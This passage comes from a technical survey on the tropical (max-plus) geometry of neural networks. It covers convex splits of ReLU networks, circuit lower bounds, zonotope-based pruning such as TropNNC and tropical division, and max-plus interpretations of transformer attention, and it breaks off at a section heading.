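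In any split, F and G also have a number for each wall. These numbers can't be negative, because F and G are convex. On each wall, F's number minus G's must equal the function's number. So F must bend at least as sharply as the function wherever the function bends upward, and G must bend wherever the function bends downward. Any further bend must appear equally in F and G. Once we fix the walls on which F and G may bend, these conditions are linear equations and inequalities, and their solutions form a decomposition polyhedron. Each point of the polyhedron is one split, if we ignore affine differences.

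A split is reduced if the only convex functions that can be subtracted from both halves, leaving both convex, are affine. Brandenburg and colleagues proved that the reduced splits are exactly the points on the polyhedron's bounded faces. A linear program that minimizes the total bending finds one of them. A split is minimal if no other split has fewer terms in one half without having more in the other. Every minimal split is a corner of the polyhedron, so checking all the corners finds a minimal split in finite time, although there may be a great many to check.

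Some functions have only one corner and therefore a unique minimal split. One is the second-largest of n numbers, which equals the largest sum of two of the numbers minus the largest number:

max over pairs (xᵢ + xⱼ) − max over i (xᵢ).

For (3, 1, 4, 2) this gives 7 − 4 = 3. For ten numbers, F has 45 terms, one per pair, and G has ten, one per number, so the terms have a clear meaning here. An older construction extends every upward bend into a full hyperplane and gives a different split. For three numbers, it gives the sum of the three pairwise maxima minus twice the largest number. F then has six terms instead of three, because the construction in effect adds the largest number to both F and G. ARC's trained networks output a score for each position, not the second-largest value, so this split does not directly describe them.

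Networks with one hidden layer also have a unique minimal split. Once units that switch along the same hyperplane are merged, F contains the units with positive output weights and G contains those with negative ones. This merging reduces the copying network x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) to x − 0, which contains no maximum. When a function is already convex, its minimal split is the function itself minus zero. Every exact circuit for the maximum of four numbers, including all 24 tournaments, therefore reduces to max(a, b, c, d) − 0.

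The minimal split thus passes the copying test and can be used to recognize an exact maximum in any layout, but it discards the differences between layouts. The algorithm's own split preserves some of these differences, but in a form that is hard to read.

Small errors in trained weights are a further problem. Suppose a copying network has learned 0.99 where it should have learned 1, so that it computes max(0, x) − 0.99·max(0, −x). The two bends no longer cancel, and the minimal split becomes max(x, 0.99x) − 0, so a 1% copying error looks like a comparison between two candidates.

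### Where the simplest split fails

Tran and Wang proved in 2024 that every function of two inputs whose linear pieces have no constant terms has a unique minimal split. Their method builds the Newton polygon of F from the function's upward bends. Each upward bend gives one edge, which is perpendicular to the wall where the bend occurs and as long as the change in slope there. If these edges do not form a closed polygon, one extra edge closes the gap.

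An example from Brandenburg and colleagues, written as a formula, is max(0, min(x, y, (x + y)/3)). It bends upward along the positive x-axis and the positive y-axis, which supplies two edges of length 1 at right angles. The missing edge is the hypotenuse, of length √2. The resulting split is

max(0, −x, −y) − max(−x, −y, −(x + y)/3).

At x = y = 3 this gives 0 − (−2) = 2, the correct value. The missing edge corresponds to a new wall along the part of the line x = y where both inputs are negative. The function is zero on both sides of this wall, but both halves switch between −x and −y there. So even a unique minimal split can contain a comparison that has no effect on the output.

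Fixing the walls in advance also risks missing a split with fewer terms. Extending the function's two upward bends into full lines does not produce the new wall, and the best split on those lines has four terms in each half instead of three.

For more than two inputs, Tran and Wang suggested building a polygon for each place where walls meet and gluing the polygons together along matching edges. Brandenburg and colleagues found a function of three inputs for which this is impossible, because four of its polygons don't fit together. No known finite procedure is guaranteed to find a minimal split in general. A function may also have several minimal splits, since one split can have fewer terms in F and another fewer in G.

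### Counting terms before and after pruning

Without a general way to find the simplest split, software has to settle for less. TropicalNN.jl prunes redundant terms from each half separately.

This can remove many terms. A half that adds up ten ReLU units expands into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms, one for each combination of active units. With two inputs, at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of these combinations can occur over an area, by the earlier formula for lines in the plane, and Zhang and colleagues derived the same limit from Newton polytopes. In the tournament, pruning and merging reduce 384 terms to 25, but only four of those would remain if pruning could also remove what the halves have in common.

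Lezeau and colleagues counted terms in small networks with two inputs. With one hidden layer of two to eight units, trained and untrained networks had about the same share of redundant terms. Networks with two hidden layers had substantially more terms than networks with the same number of units in one layer, both before and after pruning, and their term counts rose quickly with width. In a classifier with ten hidden units, a considerable share of the terms was redundant throughout training.

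These counts measure the size of a formula. Lezeau and colleagues point out that the number of terms is a property of the chosen representation, not of the function. Redundancy is also similar before and after training, which suggests that much of it comes from the construction rather than from what the network learned.

### Extracting only the terms that data uses

Another way to shorten the list is to ignore terms that never matter for real inputs. *TropEx* (Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021) used a data set to extract linear terms and examined their coefficients, whereas earlier research had mostly counted linear regions or studied their shapes. It found that convolutional and fully connected networks use their linear regions differently to generalize. Because the paper was about generalization, it did not test whether any term was a candidate in a selection.

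Recent work still uses the linear function that is active at a single input. *Tapping into the Black Box* (2025) writes it as a product of weight matrices with gates between them. For a network with two hidden layers and no biases, the output is

W₃ · D₂ · W₂ · D₁ · W₁ · x,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off.

For the tournament on (3, 1, 4, 2), multiplying the matrices gives (0, 0, 1, 0), so the network returns the third number. This vector is also the winning term of F minus the winning term of G, (0, 2, 3, 6) − (0, 2, 2, 6). Any convex function added to both halves cancels in that subtraction, so the result is the same for every split. Repeating the calculation over a varied data set gives four different vectors, one per candidate, and takes little more computation than running the network on each input.

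For an exact maximum, the active linear functions are much easier to read than either convex function. But each one shows only the winner for that input, not the numbers it beat. Like the minimal split, they also describe the function and not the circuit. A change from one linear function to another is not evidence of selection, as the absolute value showed. The tournament is an easy case because we already know that "return the third number" is a candidate. In the MNIST classifiers with 16 hidden units, the corresponding list would contain thousands of functions of 784 pixels.

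### What subtraction saves

The extra terms in the two convex functions would matter less if we could train networks that never subtract. Such a network computes a single maximum of linear terms, with no second function to cancel any of them. Avoiding subtraction doesn't require a larger network for finding the largest of n numbers, since n − 1 two-way maxima are enough. It can require a much larger one when the candidates are combinations of shared parts.

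*Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (Hertrich and Stargalla, 2026) proves this for directed spanning trees. The graph has n nodes, including a root, and a weighted arrow from each non-root node to every other node. A directed spanning tree consists of one outgoing arrow from each non-root node, chosen so that following the arrows from any node leads to the root. Its score is the sum of its arrows' weights, and the task is to compute the highest score. There are nⁿ⁻² possible trees, which is 100 million for ten nodes.

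A short calculation finds the best score if subtraction is available. It removes the nodes one at a time, leaving the root until last. When it removes node k, it records the weight yₖ of k's best outgoing arrow and then updates the arrow from each remaining node i to each remaining node j:

wᵢⱼ ← max(wᵢⱼ, wᵢₖ + wₖⱼ − yₖ).

The highest score is the sum of the recorded weights.

Suppose node 3 is the root and the weights are w₁₂ = 5, w₁₃ = 1, w₂₁ = 4 and w₂₃ = 2. Choosing the largest-weight arrow out of each node would give 5 + 4 = 9, but those two arrows form a loop between nodes 1 and 2. The calculation first removes node 1 and records y₁ = 5. Node 2 can then go directly to the root, which adds 2, or go through node 1. Going through node 1 adds 4 + 1 for the two arrows but subtracts the 5 already recorded, for a total of 0. The update keeps the larger value, 2, and the answer is 5 + 2 = 7.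 Subtraction lets the calculation revise an earlier choice without keeping a separate record of every alternative.

For 100 nodes, this takes about 960,000 operations. Hertrich and Stargalla's lower bound implies that a circuit restricted to maxima, additions and multiplication by positive constants needs at least 1.7 billion additions. The gap grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

The proof shows that a small circuit without subtraction would have to build the trees in a few batches. Within a batch, every partial choice of one kind must combine with every partial choice of a second kind to form a valid mixture of trees. Suppose the first kind involves arrows leaving one group of nodes, and the second supplies all the arrows leaving the remaining nodes. Then for any node i in the first group and j in the second, the batch cannot contain both a tree with an arrow from i to j and another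 with an arrow from j to i, because mixing parts of the two trees would put too much weight on a loop. This rules out at least two-ninths of all arrows, so each batch can cover only an exponentially small share of the trees.

The result also holds for input-convex neural networks, which allow negative weights only on connections from the inputs. Researchers have proposed such networks partly because enforced convexity can make a model easier to interpret. Hertrich and Stargalla proved the bound for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. Computing the best tree score takes exponentially many of these units in an input-convex network, but only on the order of n³ in an unrestricted one. So avoiding subtraction to make a network's candidates readable can make the network exponentially larger.

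The theorem also limits how far we can clean up a convex split of an ordinary network. The best tree score is itself convex, so its minimal split is the function minus zero, and the terms are exactly the trees. Each term is a real candidate, but there are far too many to list. The two-pile algorithm avoids the list by turning the short calculation into two halves that are both cheap to compute without subtraction. For three nodes, it gives

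F = max(w₁₂, w₁₃) + max(w₂₃ + max(w₁₂, w₁₃), w₂₁ + w₁₃),

G = max(w₁₂, w₁₃).

One of the terms of F is w₁₂ + w₁₃ + w₂₁, which is not a tree because two of its three arrows form a loop. Terms like this make the halves hard to read, but they also keep the circuits that compute the halves small. Subtracting G from both halves would leave only trees in F, but for large n no small circuit without subtraction can compute what remains.

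Hertrich and Stargalla have so far proved this gap only for directed spanning trees. They also proved that circuits without subtraction need exponential size to compute the best one-to-one assignment of n workers to n jobs, but whether an unrestricted network of manageable size can compute it exactly is still unknown. Their bounds apply to exact computation and leave open how large a circuit without subtraction must be to approximate the same functions. A trained network is only approximately right, so a readable approximation of reasonable size may still be possible.

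## Pruning networks by simplifying their polytopes

A readable approximation of a network would probably have to be smaller than the network. Engineers already prune networks by deleting or merging units, so that the networks take less compute to run. Tropical pruning chooses which units to delete or merge by comparing polytopes. If it removed redundant units and kept the network's own comparisons, those comparisons would be easier to find.

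### Hidden units as line segments

A zonotope is a sum of line segments. Its generators are vectors g₁, …, gₙ, and it consists of every point λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ in which each λ is between 0 and 1. One generator gives a segment, and two that are not parallel give a parallelogram.

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit supplies a generator. Suppose a unit has input weights a and bias b, and a positive weight c connects it to the output. It contributes

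c·ReLU(a·x + b) = max(0, ca·x + cb),

which is a maximum of two linear terms. Plotting each term's slope together with its constant gives two points, the origin and c(a, b), and the segment between them is the unit's polytope. Adding functions adds their polytopes, so the units with positive output weights together form a zonotope, the positive zonotope P. The units with negative output weights form the negative zonotope Q in the same way, once we remove the minus signs. The output is the maximum belonging to P minus the maximum belonging to Q, plus any output bias. Zhang and colleagues describe zonotopes as the geometric building blocks of neural networks.

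For the three-unit maximum, ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q), all the constants are zero, so we can draw the zonotopes in the plane. The positive generators, (1, −1) and (0, 1), span a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which correspond to the terms 0, p − q, q and p. The only negative generator is (0, −1), so Q is a segment.

### Why similar zonotopes give similar outputs

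The Hausdorff distance between two shapes is the greatest distance from any point of either shape to the other shape. Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2026), in *TropNNC*, use it to bound how much a network's output can change. Let F and F′ be tropical polynomials whose polytopes, with constants included, are P and P′. For every input x within distance r of the origin,

|F(x) − F′(x)| ≤ √(r² + 1) · H(P, P′),

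where H is the Hausdorff distance.

To prove the bound, fix x. The value F(x) is a·x + b for some corner (a, b) of P. Let (u, v) be the point of P′ nearest to that corner. Every point of P′ gives a linear function that never exceeds F′, so F′(x) is at least u·x + v. Therefore F(x) − F′(x) is at most (a − u)·x + (b − v), which is the dot product of (a − u, b − v) and (x, 1). The first vector has length at most H(P, P′) and the second has length at most √(r² + 1). A dot product cannot exceed the product of the lengths, so F(x) − F′(x) is at most H(P, P′)·√(r² + 1). Swapping F and F′ gives the same bound on F′(x) − F(x). For a whole network with one hidden layer, we add the bounds for the positive and negative zonotopes of every output.

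*Neural Network Approximation Based on Hausdorff Distance of Tropical Zonotopes* (Misiakos et al., 2022) proves an earlier, weaker version that measures distances only from corner to corner. The newer version also allows the nearest point to lie on an edge or inside the shape.

### Merging two nearly parallel units

Consider the network

ReLU(x + 0.1y) + ReLU(x − 0.1y).

Its generators, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), are about 11 degrees apart and span a thin rhombus. TropNNC replaces them with their sum, (2, 0), the generator of the single unit ReLU(2x). The new zonotope is the long diagonal of the rhombus. The other two corners of the rhombus are 0.1 away from this diagonal, so the Hausdorff distance between the old and new zonotopes is 0.1.

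For inputs within 10 of the origin, the theorem limits the error to 0.1 × √101, or about 1.005. The largest actual error is 1, reached at x = 0, y = 10, where the original network outputs 1 and the merged unit outputs 0. Errors occur only in the thin wedges between the two original units' boundaries, where one unit is on and the other is off. Everywhere else, the merged unit matches the original network exactly. At x = 3, y = 4, for instance, the original gives 3.4 + 2.6 = 6, and so does ReLU(2x).

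The earlier method of Misiakos and colleagues replaced a group with its mean instead of its sum. Here that would give ReLU(x), which outputs 3 instead of 6 at the same point, and the Hausdorff distance would be 1, ten times larger.

### TropNNC layer by layer

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, TropNNC has three steps.

1. It computes every unit's generator and separates the positive ones from the negative ones.
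2. It sorts each set into groups of similar generators with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. It replaces each group with one unit whose generator is the group's sum.

Merging is harder when a layer has many outputs, as most do, because a merged unit can have a different output weight for each output but only one set of input weights. Fotopoulos and colleagues give an example with one input and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and a unit that always outputs 1. The two outputs are 3·ReLU(x) + 5 and 4·ReLU(x) + 2. Summing the generators separately for each output would give (3, 5) and (4, 2), which point in different directions, so no single unit can supply both. TropNNC instead averages the input weights and biases and sums the output weights, which gives the unit ReLU(0.5x + 0.5) with output weights 8 and 6. At x = 1 both outputs are still correct, but at x = 0 they are 4 and 3 instead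 of 5 and 2.

To reduce such errors, one can optionally find the best output weights for the new unit with its input weights fixed, then do the reverse, and repeat a few times.

TropNNC compresses a deep network one hidden layer at a time, from first to last, treating the weighted sums entering the next layer as the current layer's outputs. It compresses convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, by merging whole channels. It needs no training data. There is also an error bound for the whole network, but it is based on the worst errors in every layer occurring together and reinforcing one another, which is very unlikely in practice.

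The choice of groups can matter more than the merging rule, as another example from the paper shows:

ReLU(−x + 5) + ReLU(x + 5) + ReLU(x).

Reducing this to two units by plain distance groups the first two generators, (−1, 5) and (1, 5), because their constants are large and equal. Their sum is (0, 10), so the merged unit always outputs 10. As x becomes more negative, the original function rises without limit, but the compressed one stays at 10. Ignoring the constants when forming groups merges the last two units instead, giving ReLU(−x + 5) + ReLU(2x + 5). This is exact for large positive and negative x and never off by more than 2.5. In some of the experiments, TropNNC therefore leaves out the constants and also groups units by the direction of their input weights.

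### Accuracy after compression

Fotopoulos and colleagues tested TropNNC on image classifiers without retraining them after compression. They first compressed the final linear layer of a small convolutional network. On MNIST, when they kept 5% of the layer's neurons, accuracy fell from 98.54% to 97.06% with TropNNC and to 95.17% with the 2022 method. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar data set of clothing images, accuracy fell from 89.16% to 87.42% with TropNNC and to 81.48% with the 2022 method.

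The team also compared TropNNC with ThiNet, which uses training images to find the channels that contribute least to the next layer. TropNNC did better than ThiNet on a fully connected MNIST network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. It matched or beat ThiNet on the linear layers of AlexNet and matched it on the convolutional layers of VGG. The tests on AlexNet and VGG, two older image classifiers, used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

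The largest advantage was over CUP, which also groups similar channels but keeps one existing channel from each group instead of constructing a new one. These are the results for VGG on CIFAR-10, which has 14.7 million parameters and 93.64% accuracy before compression:

| Compression setting | CUP: parameters | CUP: accuracy | TropNNC: parameters | TropNNC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 6.24 million | 92.41% | 5.22 million | 93.58% |
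| Medium | 4.62 million | 67.91% | 3.61 million | 93.02% |
| Strong | 3.61 million | 16.02% | 2.75 million | 91.71% |

The refinement step accounts for part of this. Without it, accuracy at 2.75 million parameters is 86.2%.

TropNNC performed much worse on ResNet18, a network with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, cutting the network from 11.69 to 9.84 million parameters reduced accuracy from 69.75% to 59.15%. Fotopoulos and colleagues suggest that TropNNC approximates a block's output well but not the sum of that output and the input, which the next block receives. They have not tested this explanation. Transformer language models also have residual connections, so they may have the same problem.

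### Dividing one maximum by another

A second approach to tropical pruning uses division. Dividing in max-plus algebra means subtracting, and the result is often not a tropical polynomial. Tropical division therefore uses a quotient and a remainder, as with whole numbers. *Revisiting Tropical Polynomial Division* (Kordonis and Maragos, 2025) defines the quotient of p by d as the largest tropical polynomial q for which d + q never exceeds p. The remainder is the smallest tropical polynomial r for which max(d + q, r) equals p everywhere.

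In one of their examples,

p = max(−2x − 1, 1, x + 1, 3x − 3) and d = max(x, 2x − 1).

The difference p − d bends downward at x = 1, where it equals 1. The quotient q must be convex, so it passes below this bend in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 2. At x = 1, q is therefore 0.5 and d + q is 1.5, but p is 2. The remainder, x + 1, equals 2 there, so the maximum of d + q and the remainder matches p.

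In general, the quotient is the largest convex function that lies on or below p − d. An exact algorithm finds it by computing a convex hull, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so it is practical only for small examples.

Kordonis and Maragos compress a network by dividing each half of its convex split by the constant 0, the tropical counterpart of 1. The exact quotient would be the half itself, so the compression comes from limiting the quotient to a few linear terms. An approximate algorithm assigns each of a few hundred sample inputs to whichever term is currently largest there. It then fits each term as closely as possible to its own samples, without exceeding the half at any sample, and repeats both steps. Each term's slope must lie inside the half's zonotope, so we can obtain it by switching each hidden unit partly on. The result is a network with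 two maxout units, one for each half.

The preprint *Revisiting Tropical Polynomial Division* (2023) reports error rates for telling two classes apart and compares its method with L1 pruning, which deletes the units with the smallest weights. For an MNIST network with 100 hidden units, the average error over all 45 pairs of digits was 0.4%. With three terms per maxout unit and 6% of the parameters, the error was 1.1%, compared with 21.4% for L1 pruning. On CIFAR-10, keeping 0.57% of the parameters in a large fully connected layer raised the average error from 2.74% to 4.06%. L1 pruning gave 43.6%, not much better than guessing.

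Distinguishing all ten CIFAR-10 classes was much harder. The original network had an error of 14.2%. With about 5% of the layer's parameters, the compressed version had an error of 40.1%, or 26.4% with a small extra network to combine the terms. L1 pruning had an error of 57.3%. The journal version adds tests on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and again finds the method competitive when very few parameters remain.

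To tell a 3 from a 5, the compressed network computes the largest of three linear functions of the pixels, minus the largest of three others. The two-class results look promising for interpretability because we could display all six functions as images. The compressed network's error is 2.21%, compared with 1.05% for the original. But the six functions come from fitting the original network's output at sample points, so they don't show how its hidden units computed that output. In a separate test on a random tropical polynomial, different starting groups led to different solutions. Other sets of six functions would therefore probably fit about as well, and we should not assume that the original network compared these six.

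### Earlier tropical pruning

In *Tropical Polynomial Division and Neural Networks* (2019), Smyrnis and Maragos introduced a way to simplify networks by division, for polynomials with integer coefficients. They extended it to classifiers with many classes in 2020.

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) tried to preserve only the boundary between classes in *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*. For two outputs F₁ − G₁ and F₂ − G₂, the boundary is where F₁ + G₂ equals F₂ + G₁, so it lies among the bends of max(F₁ + G₂, F₂ + G₁). The polytope of this function is the convex hull of two zonotopes. Their method keeps the zonotopes' generators close to the originals while a penalty pushes whole generators to zero. It removed about 90% of the parameters in the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG16 with little loss of accuracy. On MNIST, with 10% of the neurons left, it reached 97.99%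 accuracy, compared with 92.79% for the method of Smyrnis and Maragos.

### Pruning a maximum

The three-unit maximum shows what these methods do to a comparison. To reduce it to two units, single-output TropNNC has to merge the two positive generators, because it never mixes positive and negative ones. Their sum is (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0), so the compressed network is

ReLU(p) − ReLU(−q).

This correctly gives 3 for p = 3, q = 1, but gives 1 instead of 3 for p = 1, q = 3. The comparator has disappeared, and no remaining unit receives both p and q. The Hausdorff bound is large enough to reveal the problem. The two generators are 135 degrees apart, and the distance between the old and new zonotopes is 1, which allows errors as large as the inputs. With a sensible threshold, TropNNC would leave all three units unchanged.

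In the four-number tournament, too, no two units in the same layer have input weights pointing in the same direction, so every merge introduces error. The 24 layouts either remain as different from one another as before or stop computing the maximum.

Pruning is more useful when training has spread one comparator over several similar units. Suppose that a network contains

0.5·ReLU(p − 0.9q) + 0.5·ReLU(p − 1.1q)

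in place of ReLU(p − q). The generators are (0.5, −0.45) and (0.5, −0.55), and their sum is (1, −1), so merging them produces exactly the comparator we would want to find. It also hides an imperfection. At p = q = 10, the two original units contribute 0.5, while the merged unit contributes 0. The pruned network is a better comparator than the one that training produced, so any explanation based on it would have to be checked against the original weights.

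Dividing the positive half by the negative half can simplify a network further, though Kordonis and Maragos do not do this when compressing networks. For the three-unit maximum, this means dividing max(0, p − q, q, p) by max(0, −q). Their difference, max(p, q), is already convex, so it is the quotient and no remainder is needed. The copying units are gone, and the two remaining terms are the candidates. For any convex function, this division gives the minimal split from the previous section.

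A tiny error in the weights can make this division impossible. The copying network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has the quotient x. If training makes the second term 1.01·max(0, −x), the difference has slope 1.01 on the left and slope 1 on the right. A line that stays below it everywhere would need a slope of at least 1.01 and at most 1. No such line exists, so the only quotient is minus infinity. Restricting the inputs to a bounded range avoids this, but the quotient then depends on the range.

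### Pruning as an interpretability tool

Unlike listing linear regions, tropical pruning works directly from the weights and scales to networks with millions of parameters. But it detects redundancy, which is unrelated to selection. A network fitted to a smooth curve can have as many nearly parallel units as one that picks the best of several moves, and TropNNC would merge those units the same way in both networks.

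TropNNC also works on one hidden layer at a time. It can roughly preserve a tournament layer's function without showing that the layer's inputs are the winners of an earlier round, or that the next layer will compare its outputs again.

Merging similar units can remove information a selection circuit needs. In ARC's ten-number network, neurons 6 and 7 have similar rounded input weights, about 35 degrees apart, and neuron 1 relies on the difference between their outputs. Their output weights into neuron 1 are +1 and −1, so merging the two neurons and adding these weights would give zero, and neuron 1 would receive nothing from either. TropNNC takes output weights into account when it groups units, so this merge is less likely but still possible under strong compression.

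The opposite problem arises when two units cancel each other. If they have identical input weights and opposite output weights, deleting both leaves the output unchanged. But one belongs to the positive zonotope and the other to the negative one, so both zonotopes shrink and the Hausdorff bound is positive. The bound has the same weakness as the convex split it is based on, because it counts parts that the two halves have in common.

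None of these pruning papers reports inspecting the circuit left after tropical pruning. Fotopoulos et al. and Kordonis and Maragos judge their compressed classifiers by accuracy and size, not by what the remaining units compute. Alfarra et al. come closest. They plotted the decision-boundary polytopes of a network with two inputs and 40 hidden units after deleting its smallest weights and retraining it. The polytope kept its orientation when retraining started from the network's original initial weights, and changed much more when retraining started from new random weights. However, the plots show only the shape of the boundary, and the experiment used ordinary pruning by weight size rather than tropical pruning.

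A small experiment could test this directly by training a wide network to return the largest of four numbers, pruning it with TropNNC, and checking whether units like ReLU(a − b) become easier to recognize than in the original network. Repeating the test on a network trained to return the average of the four numbers would show whether pruning also produces units that look like comparators when the task involves no selection.

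## Attention and dynamic programming in max-plus form

The maxima in a ReLU network's tropical formula need not range over candidates. In a best-path problem they do. Suppose that moving from node i of a graph to node j earns a reward wᵢⱼ, and that vⱼ is the best total reward from j onward to a goal. Then

vᵢ = max over j of (wᵢⱼ + vⱼ).

Each term in this maximum represents a possible next move and its score. The recurrence is an example of dynamic programming, which builds the best solution to a large problem from the best solutions to smaller ones.

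### Best paths as a matrix product

In ordinary arithmetic, entry i of the product of a matrix w and a vector v is the sum over j of wᵢⱼ·vⱼ. Replacing the sum with a maximum and the multiplication with addition gives the recurrence above, so one round of updates is a max-plus matrix-vector product.

Take a graph with three nodes, where node 3 is the goal. Moving from 1 to 2 earns 4, from 1 to 3 earns 5, and from 2 to 3 earns 3. Staying at the goal earns 0, and every other move is impossible, so its reward is −∞. Initially, only the goal has a finite value.

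| Round | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |
| 1 | max(4 − ∞, 5 + 0) = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 |
| 2 | max(4 + 3, 5 + 0) = 7 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 |

The first round finds the direct route from node 1, and the second finds the better route through node 2. Recording which j attains each maximum gives the route itself. The Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths does the same with edge lengths and minima instead of rewards and maxima.

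After T rounds, v₁ is the maximum over all routes to the goal with at most T moves. It is a tropical polynomial in the rewards, and each linear term represents a complete plan. The recurrence computes this maximum without listing the plans or using subtraction. A circuit for the best directed spanning tree, by contrast, can be small only if it uses subtraction. For best paths, the tropical formula and the search algorithm are the same calculation, so a network that ran this recurrence would be an ideal target for a tropical method.

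### What softmax does to a maximum

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, compare tokens through attention. An attention head scores each token by taking the dot product of the current token's "query" vector and that token's "key" vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors.

Suppose two tokens have scores 1 and 0 and values 0 and 5. Softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 1.34. Multiplying both scores by 5 changes the weights to 0.993 and 0.007 and the output to 0.03. As the multiplier β grows, the output approaches 0, the value of the token with the higher score.

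*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) bounds the head's output in the same way that the first section bounds softmax. With N tokens and a top score that leads every other score by at least δ, the output is within D(N − 1)e^(−βδ) of the winning token's value, where D is the largest distance between that value and any other token's value. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the token with the largest weight is the same at every β.

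At a finite β, however, the largest weight can be small. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that if n scores all lie within a range s, no token's weight can exceed eˢ/n. They ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found that a head's scores spanned 5.69 on average. With that range and 4,000 tokens, no token can receive more than about 7% of a head's attention. The widest range was 14.78, which is enough for a nearly hard choice, so some heads may be much closer to a maximum than others.

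Replacing softmax with a hard maximum after training helps only if the scores are accurate. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained networks to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16 and tested them on sets of 4,096. One network, which compared priorities directly but counted the results softly, was right 42% of the time. With hard comparisons, the same weights were right at least 99.96% of the time, so training had found the correct comparison and the soft count had caused the errors. An ordinary softmax network reached only 36.3% with a hard maximum. Its scores contained errors that depended on the item's class and were equivalent to a few thousandths of the priority range, which rarely matters among 16 items but often changes the winner among thousands.

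### The transformer as a tropical circuit

Alpay and Senturk (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Thought* that a transformer performs the best-path recurrence when its attention is infinitely sharp. In their main theorem, the output for token i approaches max over j of (Aᵢⱼ + vⱼ) as β grows, where Aᵢⱼ is the attention score and vⱼ the value. They conclude that L layers carry out L steps of Bellman–Ford on a graph of tokens, and suggest that this explains chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

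The theorem is wrong as stated. The proof correctly shows that the output approaches the value of the token with the highest score, but its last step equates this value with the max-plus product, and the two generally differ. In the two-token example, the output approaches 0, while the max-plus product is max(1 + 0, 0 + 5) = 5.

The three-node graph shows why the theorem fails. If the rewards are attention scores, node 1's highest score is the 5 for moving straight to node 3, so hard attention copies node 3's value and ignores node 2, however high node 2's value is. Hard attention considers only the next move, while Bellman–Ford also counts the rewards after it and finds the route worth 7. The conclusion about L layers depends on the theorem, so it fails too. It also assumes that every layer uses the same scores, but each layer of an ordinary transformer computes its own.

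Su and Liu describe the limit correctly. With fixed values, infinitely sharp attention is a selector that returns one token's value throughout each region of query space. A max-plus formula appears only if the values grow with β too. If token j's value is e^(βuⱼ) for some fixed uⱼ, then the logarithm of the output, divided by β, approaches

max over j of (Aᵢⱼ + uⱼ) − max over j of Aᵢⱼ.

If the scores are 1 and 0 and the corresponding values of u are 0 and 5, this is 5 − 1 = 4. Su and Liu introduce these values as a mathematical device, not as a description of a standard transformer.

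Alpay and Senturk report no experiments, so their paper gives no evidence that a trained language model runs Bellman–Ford. They acknowledge that real transformers work at finite β and leave open whether trained models use approximate path-finding.

### Building the maximum into the layer

Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, designed an attention layer that does compute a max-plus product. It works in four steps:

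1. It takes the logarithm of each positive input and subtracts a learned constant. Inputs that are zero or negative become −∞.
2. It computes queries, keys and values by max-plus multiplication with learned weights.
3. It scores a query q against a key k by taking the largest coordinate of q − k minus the smallest, and reversing the sign. For q = (3, 1) and k = (2, 2), the differences are 1 and −1, so the score is −2.
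4. It outputs max over j of (Sᵢⱼ + vⱼ), where Sᵢⱼ is the score, and exponentiates the result to return to ordinary numbers.

The fourth step has the form of the best-path recurrence. Unlike hard softmax attention, it takes the values into account when it chooses.

Hashemi and colleagues proved that for any graph with N nodes, some network with T of these layers and N heads per layer reproduces T rounds of the recurrence. Their construction gives each node its own head, which scores the node's neighbours at 0 and all other nodes too low to attain the maximum. The rewards enter through the values. They also proved that, with enough heads, stacks of these layers can compute any function built from maxima and sums. In both constructions, the layers pass max-plus quantities to one another without the exponential step.

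These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but they do not show that training finds them. The experiments could not test the path construction because the trained models had one layer with two heads.

The models trained on eleven algorithmic tasks with inputs of length 8. The team then tested them on length 64, or 16 for graph problems, against ordinary softmax and a version whose temperature adapts to the input, which Veličković and colleagues had proposed. Some of the results on longer inputs were:

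| Task | Measure | Softmax | Adaptive softmax | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the k-th smallest number | F1 score (higher is better) | 3% | 17% | 68% |
| Find the outermost points of a set | F1 score | 45% | 49% | 95% |
| Decide whether three numbers reach a target sum | F1 score | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Best value that fits in a knapsack | Squared error (lower is better) | 41 | 37 | 24 |
| Shortest paths between all pairs of nodes | Squared error | 37.57 | 38.09 | 20.08 |

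The team also tested unfamiliar number ranges and deliberately altered inputs. The tropical version did best in 29 of the 33 combinations of task and test. One exception was shortest paths with larger edge weights, where adaptive softmax had a slightly lower error. The tropical network extrapolated better than the others but did not compute shortest paths exactly. Its squared error of 20.08 in the table means that predicted distances were typically off by about 4.5, in graphs with edge lengths from 1 to 15.

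Tropical attention maps also stayed focused on long inputs, which Hashemi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network had learned the structure of the algorithm. But the maximum over tokens is built into the layer before training, just as every ReLU unit contains a maximum. To show that the trained network selects among candidates, one would still have to find out what the scores and values represent, then change them to see whether the choice changes accordingly. The design makes this easier because each output coordinate normally has a single winning token, which can be recorded.

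### Reading the comparison in a max-of-k transformer

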